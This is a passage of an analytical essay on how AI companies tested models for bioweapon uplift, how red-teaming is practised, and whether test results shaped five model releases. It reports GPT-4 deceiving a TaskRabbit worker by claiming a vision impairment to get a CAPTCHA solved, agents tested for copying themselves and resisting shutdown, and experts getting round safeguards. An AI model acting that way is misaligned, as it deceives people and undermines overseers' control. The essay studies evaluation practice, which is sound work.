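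The critics had a good point. Accuracy rose on almost all the tasks in both groups, and a correction applied task by task doesn't account for that pattern. The correction also guards against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger is the more serious error in a warning system, as OpenAI itself wrote. But if OpenAI had switched to total accuracy after seeing the data, it would have been choosing the test that gave a result. The trial is best read as some evidence of a modest benefit to trained biologists who had a version of GPT-4 without refusals. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large a benefit would be dangerous.

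Walsh also criticized OpenAI's scoring. It gave no credit for later steps if a participant had missed an earlier one, so someone who made a single early mistake could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. RAND had studied only planning, so he thought it overstated its result when it announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

### What trials of this size can show

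A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With $n$ people in each group and the usual 5% threshold, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people's scores vary. OpenAI had 25 people in each group, which gives $d \approx 0.8$. A benefit of this size is large. It would lift the average person with the model above nearly 80% of the people without it. OpenAI used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and brings the figure down to about 0.7, but a correction for ten comparisons would push it back up to nearly 1.

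The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, OpenAI would have needed about 390 people in each group.

RAND's main comparison had only eight teams on one side and four on the other, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.7 points on RAND's scale. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores puts the effect of having a model between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would leave the average plan with multiple flaws by RAND's definitions. RAND therefore had fairly good evidence that the models hadn't made these teams' plans workable, but it couldn't rule out a moderate improvement.

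A trial that counts successes needs even more people than one that compares averages. On one of OpenAI's tasks, 1 of the 25 biologists without GPT-4 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 25 who had it. If those were the true success rates, GPT-4 would make a biologist four times as likely to succeed, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. A trial would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

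The same problem arises when nobody succeeds. If each person has a probability $p$ of success, the probability that all of $n$ people fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if all thirty people in a test fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, researchers would need about 300 failures with no successes. Even 1% could be too high if many people tried, since one success might be a catastrophe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who criticised OpenAI's study, likewise argued that even a tiny effect in this field could change the world. He added that the GPT-4 result could not show whether GPT-5 would help someone over the threshold.

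Money only partly explains why the trials were so small. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh. At that rate, two groups of 390 biologists each, working five hours, would earn about $390,000, which is little next to the cost of training a frontier model. OpenAI also kept the trial small on purpose, because every participant learns something about creating biological threats and each repeat of the test would need new participants. Finding hundreds of biologists who could pass the background checks would also be hard.

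A company can still report a small trial honestly by giving the largest uplift that its data can't rule out. Without that number, readers learn very little from "no significant difference" and can easily misread it as "no difference".

### Passing the quick tests

Question sets seemed to offer a simpler argument. A model that knew little virology could hardly teach a novice to make a virus, so a low score was reassuring whatever else the test left out. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces another biology benchmark, lists several of these sets. One contains graduate-level questions that experts have confirmed are hard to answer with a search engine. Another, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems, and researchers have compared models' answers with those of human experts.

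Models soon became too capable for many of these tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. With scores this high, there was no longer an easy argument that models were safe. But the scores didn't establish danger either, which left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", because a model that passes a virology exam may still be unable to guide an untrained person through weeks of practical work.

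Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published their paper about a year after its own trial of older models had found no effect. Both findings can be right, because the models had improved a great deal in between.

Companies began to treat the uncertainty as a reason for caution. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to its decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind had sometimes involved only eight to ten people,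 so researchers still needed larger ones.

### The larger trials of 2026

Three much larger studies appeared in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had people write attack plans as part of Amazon's testing of a model before release.

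| Trial | People | Time | Models | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Mostly mid-2025 models from the same companies | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
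| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 of them in biology | One or two days | One unnamed model | No "material" uplift |

The laboratory study is probably the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic mentioned supporting. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but Hong and colleagues published theirs six days before Anthropic's statement. They thanked four Anthropic employees for help with the design and received some of their funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

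Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models, with the companies' safety filters off. The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. They got goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

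Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of the 77 with models and five of the 76 without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

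Other results pointed towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. This difference was larger than chance would easily explain only when the researchers excluded people who missed too many sessions. People with models also got further on average, with a higher share of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

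Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it suggests that those models were unlikely to give those novices a very large uplift.

Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture. More practised users might have got more help from the same models, so Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as a worst case.

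The benefit was much clearer in tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts without AI scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. About 90% of the people with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

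Models gave no clear benefit in one of the eight sets of tasks, in which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this meant participants had to understand the paper but didn't have to search for it. If so, much of the uplift in the other tasks may have come from help finding the right information, which is only part of what an attacker needs. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, so the explanation is uncertain.

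Novices in both studies used largely the same generation of models, which gave them a large advantage in on-screen tests but little or no clearly measurable advantage in the laboratory. This is some of the best evidence on whether biology tests predict real outcomes, and it suggests that high scores overstate how much a model helps a beginner with practical work. The comparison is imperfect because the participants, tasks and measures all differed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results for each level of expertise.

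That last recommendation matters because beginners may not be the most dangerous users. An expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students did, although only the biologists had a version of the model without refusals. A large laboratory trial with novices can't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist.

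Gupta and colleagues ran one of the largest written trials. Some participants planned an attack with the model from the start, some planned without it, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to make improvements. The biology groups were large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation before any statistical correction, a clear improvement on 2024. Amazon found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The company then changed the model's training and filters, and reported that in a second test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

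Amazon also decided in advance what would count as material uplift, which companies had rarely done. A difference had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and be at least 10% of the scale. It had to meet both conditions among people who planned with the model from the start and also among those who used it to revise a plan.

This rule makes false alarms rare but increases false negatives. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The model improved the practical side of existing chemical weapons plans, but this did not count under Amazon's rule. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, but Amazon's rule gives more weight to avoiding false alarms.

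Even a good trial goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason its evidence on biology remained ambiguous, since more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete. A finding of danger remains useful because newer models will probably help at least as much as older ones did, but a finding of safety applies only to the models in the trial. A company that relies on a finding of safety for a later model has to explain why the improvements since then don't matter.

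*BioTIER* describes uplift studies as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on the model alone. That is true for routine testing of every new release, so companies will keep using question sets. But only trials with people can show how well scores on those question sets reflect real danger.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders can judge a biological test only if the company explains how it ran the test. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. They wrote that companies' reports often contained too little information for outsiders to confirm the quality of the tests.

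*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. According to Gupta and colleagues, no report met all 28 criteria, which is unsurprising because the companies wrote the reports before the standard existed. Several developers share more detail privately with government institutes. This helps the institutes, but independent researchers still cannot check the results.

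Some secrecy is reasonable in this field. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking scheme because they could have helped an attacker. RAND and Amazon left their models unnamed, so readers can't tell which systems the results apply to, and it is harder to see what danger this avoided. Hong and colleagues showed how much researchers can safely publish. They registered their main measure before the trial, released their analysis code and named the models. They also disclosed that after the trial, but before they knew which participants had used a model, they had lowered the pass mark for one task.

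The first version of STREAM covers only question sets and similar benchmarks. A company could follow it perfectly and still publish almost nothing about an uplift trial, even though these trials are now the main evidence in arguments about biological risk.

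## What could red-teaming show?

Question sets and uplift trials cover only the dangers somebody has already thought of. Companies and governments hoped red-teaming would find others. A red team's findings depend heavily on who is in it and how long they have.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red-teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent testers play the attacker against classified systems.

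Besides attacking software, a security red team may try a building's doors or phone an employee and pretend to be a colleague. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) describe red-teaming in military and security work as mature. From 26 interviews and visits to three public events, they found that with generative AI the word mostly means typing prompts into a finished model to get a bad answer. Practitioners who had done other kinds of red-teaming often complained that this ignored what those fields had learned.

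Success is also harder to define when testing a language model than when testing a computer network. A network's owner can write down who may read which files, so a tester who reads the payroll without permission has plainly succeeded. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a chatbot may say. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sorted 104 research papers by the harm they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would reject, such as leaking private data.

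What counts as the system being tested is also unclear. A company can test the raw model, the model after safety training, or a product that adds filters and web search, and each may fail differently. OpenAI told the US standards institute, NIST, that it repeats its red-teaming when it changes ChatGPT's interface, even if the underlying model stays the same.

Red-teaming also has no agreed stopping point. Security testers often have a specific goal, such as getting control of a particular server, but a team looking for "harmful behaviour" can always try one more prompt, so in practice it stops when its time runs out.

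"Red-teaming" now covers very different activities. RAND (2024) called its trial of attack planning, which had a comparison group, an "expert red-teaming exercise". OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it used the term informally for several kinds of testing and was looking for clearer language to avoid "false assurances".

### Three exercises from 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and the organisers of a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, all described their work as red-teaming.

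| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, biology | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand the risks of a new model before release | Judge whether models could help with biological weapons, and build a repeatable method | Let the public look for false information, bias, security flaws and other failures |
| People | More than 50 outside experts in fields from fairness to nuclear risk | Leading biosecurity experts, number not given | 2,244 conference visitors |
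| Time | Six to seven months | More than 150 hours over six months | Two and a half days, with 50 minutes for 21 tasks |
| Published | A summary with selected examples | General conclusions only | A report in 2024 and a dataset of conversations |

OpenAI began recruiting its experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) gives their number as 41. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and precursors of the released version. OpenAI's staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its release.

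OpenAI wrote that many risks remained and that the red-teaming exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". In one of its published examples, the launch version still wrote a thinly disguised antisemitic message when asked for one that Twitter wouldn't remove.

Anthropic described a much narrower project in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, five days after the White House commitments. The company and its experts first worked out what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then learned to get round the model's safeguards and questioned it through a private interface without the usual monitoring. The 150 hours averaged about six a week.

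Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing, and might become a real danger within two or three years. These were expert judgments, not measurements, and Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the important experiments still to run. It kept the details secret and briefed governments and other AI companies privately, which is reasonable for this subject but leaves outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

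The DEF CON event took place in August with White House support, and eight companies supplied models. If each visitor took one 50-minute turn, they spent nearly 1,900 hours on the models in total, more than ten times as long as Anthropic's experts did. But the time limit, which *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports, left anyone who tried every task less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to pursue a difficult attack.

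Later that month, while the organisers were still analysing the results, an official in the White House science office wrote that the event had shown that red-teaming "can successfully be adapted at scale" to AI (Mislove, 2023, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). By then the organisers could show that thousands of people would take part and find failures, but not how thorough the search had been.

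According to ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, judges at the event accepted 76% of the attempts that participants submitted for faulty maths and 61% of those for false geography. The chatbots failed less often than this, because participants chose which attempts to submit. They made 2,702 submissions in all, while the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 17,469 conversations. The results also couldn't show which company's model was safest. The conversations had no company labels, according to the organisers' report, which is excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection.

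### How much did the testers search?

A single dangerous answer proves that a model can give that answer. But when a red team stops finding failures, it can't conclude that none are left, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures it has searched for. A team that finds 40 failures may have found most of them or hardly any, and its report would look the same either way.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods shows what a red team would need to know. Suppose two teams search independently. One finds $n_1$ failures, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ failures are on both lists. The total number of failures is then roughly

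$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team lists 40 failures and the other lists 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 58 different failures, so about 42 remain to be found.

This method works only if every failure is about equally easy to find, but red teams tend to find the easy ones. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who returned repeatedly to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. If both teams do this, their lists will overlap more. With an overlap of 24, the same formula gives a total of only 50 failures, of which the teams have already found 46. The search then looks almost complete, even though just as many difficult failures may remain. The teams would also have to agree on when two prompts reveal the same failure, and there is no standard way to decide that.

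Making more attempts does not ensure that red-teaming finds new kinds of harm. Google DeepMind had one language model write about 500,000 questions to provoke another, called Gopher, and used a scoring program to pick out the offensive replies. But Feffer and colleagues point out that developers train such programs on existing collections of offensive text, which contain only certain kinds, so the programs may miss others. In 2025, a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it. The success rate of about 3.4% covers only the 44 harmful behaviours on the organisers' list and gives no indication of what the list omits.

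Microsoft's red-teaming of Bing Chat, an early product built on GPT-4, shows that a large search can miss risks. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw model to find as many risks as possible. More than 50 then tested the product, working from the resulting list, and found a series of new risks. The product itself may have introduced some of these, but a company that stopped after the first round would still have missed them.

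Red teams in computer security can't prove that a network has no holes either. Feffer and colleagues quote security researchers who wrote in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit".

Policymakers heard much the same before the Bletchley summit. On 12 September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop to inform the UK government. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion. Participants thought red-teaming was useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. For example, a user's growing dependence on a chatbot would hardly show up in a short test. They called red-teaming one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself", and advised governments not to centre mandates on it. RAND published the summary on 31 October,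 the day after President Biden ordered companies to report their red-teaming results.

### Six cases and no common method

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, used public records to compare six exercises. The six included the GPT-4 and DEF CON exercises, Anthropic's work on two versions of Claude, and the tests of Bing Chat and Gopher.

The aims of the red-teaming exercises ranged from investigating specific national security risks to finding any "harmful" behaviour, and the vaguer aims were more common. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Most testers could use a model only through the company's interface, though some experts got a version without safeguards. Researchers who had one model attack another usually needed full access to the model's parameters. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to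 50 minutes, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months.

Disclosure varied just as much. In three of the six cases, the organisation published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Companies often didn't explain what they had fixed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a problem remained.

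All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The sample could be missing such decisions, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through published reports and news stories, which would probably not cover a model that a company quietly shelved. But they also suggest why red-teaming might rarely stop a release. A company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend blocking it, and outsiders who would recommend that usually have no power to block it themselves.

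"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concluded that red-teaming was valuable, but that offering it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". That seems fair for exercises with no stated goal and no report of what changed afterwards. The paper acknowledged that companies might be doing better work in private. But companies with red-teaming experience were also asking NIST for clearer guidance. Google told NIST that people used the term as a confusing "catch-all" for AI safety testing.

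In June 2024, three weeks after the Seoul commitments listed red-teaming among "current best practices", Anthropic published an account of its red-teaming methods. The company wrote that the lack of standard practices made it hard to compare models objectively. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, summarises the trade-offs Anthropic described. Experts can investigate one threat in depth, but their work is hard to scale and often finds isolated failures that reveal little about a model's safety in ordinary use. Automated attacks are quick and can cover many risks. Public events involve more people but lack depth.

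In the same post, Anthropic recommended that companies tie the development and release of new models to red-teaming results. This makes sense for serious findings, but a clean result from an unstandardised search is a poor reason to go ahead.

### The case for open-ended probing

Red-teaming is one of the best ways to find out what fixed tests should cover. Feffer and colleagues report that red-teamers in all six of their cases uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

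*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the discovery of new risks first among the benefits of red-teaming. For example, OpenAI's testers found that the voice version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. Someone writing a standard question set could plausibly overlook that risk.

Red-teamers also help developers build better measurements. Microsoft used the failures its specialists found in Bing Chat to build larger test sets that could measure how often each problem occurred. Anthropic turned its biosecurity experts' knowledge into quantitative tests. Once a failure is in a fixed test, though, developers can train the model to pass it, so somebody has to keep looking for new failures. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) accept that AI safety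 will never be "solved" and regard human testers as crucial.

Disagreement between testers matters less when the aim is to find problems. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, published in March 2025, reported that experts who probed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for help with biological weapons had reached mixed conclusions. Experts who notice different things will together find more problems. But if a company wants to know whether its model has crossed a threshold, mixed conclusions don't give it a clear answer.

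### Standards in 2026

In 2022, Anthropic published its dataset of attacks, hoping to develop common practices with others. Four years later, the main international standard for red-teaming AI was still unfinished. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a general specification for testing AI systems in November 2025, which adapts an existing series of software-testing standards.

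ISO/IEC's specification for red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, has been an approved project since April 2025. It will cover definitions, how to choose risks and objectives, and how to plan and carry out a test. Two teams that followed it could describe their work in the same terms and might get comparable results, but they still wouldn't know what share of a model's failures they had found. A working group has also drafted ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on assessing systems that generate text. It includes red-teaming among its methods and builds on the unfinished Part 7. The government institutes' guidance of July 2026 leaves red-teaming to other documents.

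## Which model releases rested on the results?

Companies cited tests in support of their releases before there were standards for those tests. Five releases between March 2023 and October 2024 have enough of a public record to check how much the tests mattered. A release depended on a test only if a bad result would have led the company to act differently. The best signs of this are that the company had the result before it fixed its launch date and that it had a rule for acting on the result.

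### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. One of its outside testers, ARC Evals (later renamed METR), tested whether the model could keep itself running without human help.

According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, ARC Evals connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The researchers tested whether this agent, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs.

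In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. In early versions of the method, the researchers let people fix small problems for the model, so a success did not always show that the model could have done the task alone.

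In preliminary experiments, ARC Evals found the early versions of GPT-4 it tested "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". OpenAI cautioned that ARC Evals could not train the model further and never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would need to test the final model, and do its own extra training, before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky capabilities. By its own account, OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 without a reliable judgment of whether it could replicate autonomously. The system card does not include the length of the test.

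In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (May 2024), METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on these models consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform deployment decisions. Microsoft had also been running an early version of GPT-4 in Bing since 7 February 2023, five weeks before the official release.

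The test therefore seems to have confirmed a decision that OpenAI had already largely made. OpenAI would presumably have delayed the release if the agent had copied itself from server to server, but it had no obligation to wait for the results. It could at least have restricted or withdrawn the model after release, because people could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's and Microsoft's services.

Later in 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a fuller test, in which four agents built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude attempted 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that casual users who couldn't train the models further would get close to autonomous replication.

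Kinniment and colleagues found that companies' ordinary training could unintentionally make a model much better at these tasks, which is a reason to worry about releasing an untested version. They thought better agents were almost certainly possible, since they had taken only one sample from the models each time. They had seen some agents solve or nearly solve a task that required counting the dogs in a picture, but the agents failed it in the scored test. They concluded that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication by agents in the near future.

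### Claude 3 Opus, March 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, as part of its first new generation of models since its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. This time, the policy would have required ASL-3 security or a pause in training if the evaluations had produced a bad result.

According to the model card, Anthropic tested several early versions of the model for autonomy, biology and hacking capabilities, including one version that refused fewer requests. It repeated the autonomy tests on the version it meant to release, but not the biology tests, because it had already run those on a low-refusal version of the same underlying model. This is sensible, since harmlessness training is more likely to hide biological knowledge than to add any.

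The model clearly failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks, so it stayed below the alarm level, which was passing half of them. It made partial progress on some tasks and passed a simplified version of one, which was to build an imitation of Anthropic's own service. Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were enough.

That margin may have been narrower than it sounds. If the model would have passed the other two tasks in full, one more pass would have triggered the alarm. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, noted that the testers might not have drawn out the model's full abilities.

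Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) describes the company's first review of how well it had followed the policy, which found a few lapses during the first year. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests. Some evaluations had also left out standard elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers, which might have slightly improved the models' results.

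Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and its two explanations are believable. It had used the three extra days to improve the tests, and it considered the replacements more accurate than the placeholders.

The missing elicitation is harder to dismiss. The policy required testers to use the best methods the company knew, and these two were familiar and easy to use. Anthropic argued that its evaluations still showed its models were far enough from the thresholds, but it had just found weak elicitation in some of those evaluations. The argument works if the scores were so low that a modest improvement could not have mattered, but readers can't check this because the announcement gives no scores.

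Anthropic said it had learned from the review to track compliance better and to make the policy more flexible. More flexibility makes sense for a test that was three days late, but it helps with under-elicitation only if the testers use the extra time to try harder. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would have been unlikely to discover.

Of the five releases, this one could most clearly have been changed by a test result, because Anthropic had written down the consequences in advance. The result let Anthropic go ahead as planned. It ran the model as a hosted service, so it could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model later.

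### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference and eight days before both companies signed the Seoul commitments. In July the Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, by Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski. Three people familiar with the matter told them that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

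OpenAI disputed only part of this. A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

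The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the safety staff were given nine days and had no time to double-check their work. According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. If so, the hurried tests produced a false negative.

OpenAI's published results don't settle the matter. The company published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model as low risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomy, and as medium risk for persuasion, just above the cutoff for low. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a medium-risk model, so on this rating it had followed its own rules. The card does not mention the episode the Journal described.

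A week is too short for the expert red-teaming and studies with human users that took the UK institute several weeks. It might be enough for a model that is only a little more capable than one already in public use, and METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4 when it tried the model on 77 multi-step tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the short timetable, but OpenAI could not be sure that the improvement was small until it had done the tests, and it had already planned the party by then.

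The reports suggest that OpenAI expected GPT-4o to pass and used the tests to confirm the launch. A very bad result might still have delayed the release. OpenAI kept control of the model, and by holding back some features it showed that it could release a product in stages.

### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. This was the only one of the five releases that its developer could not undo, because anyone who had downloaded the model could keep it, share it and train it further.

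In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta described two uplift studies. In the hacking study, 62 Meta employees, half experts and half novices, first tried a challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Meta found no significant improvement in either group.

Each person served as their own comparison, which makes a small study more sensitive. But with 31 people in a group, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average improvement is at least about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. Everyone also used the model second, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit.

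The other study covered chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had a Llama 3 model that could run code and search the web and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount. Experts scored the plans for each stage of an attack, from getting materials to releasing the weapon.

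Meta again found no significant uplift, and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks. It said it had checked beforehand that the study was large enough, but did not publish the number of teams or the largest uplift consistent with the data.

By the standards of 2024 this was a good test. The model had better tools than in most such trials, and Meta was one of the few companies to use human participants at all. But the test measured what people could do with the model in mid-2024, and Meta's decision covered every later use of the weights. Davidson and colleagues had found that inexpensive improvements after training often improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. After releasing the weights, Meta could no longer add safeguards as such improvements appeared, so it needed much stronger evidence than OpenAI or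 Anthropic did, and an uplift study of ordinary size could not provide it.

Meta had probably decided on an open release before the results came in. Mark Zuckerberg had announced in January that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", and Meta had released two smaller Llama 3 models in April. The word "responsibly" meant a bad result could still stop a release, but Meta had not published what kind of result would do so.

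### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

The UK's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart at NIST jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. The institutes published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

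The institutes mostly compared the model with other models. On hacking tasks that the UK institute classed as apprentice level, it succeeded 36% of the time, while the best other model succeeded 29% of the time. These comparisons show how much a release would add to what people can already use, but not whether the model is close to a dangerous level.

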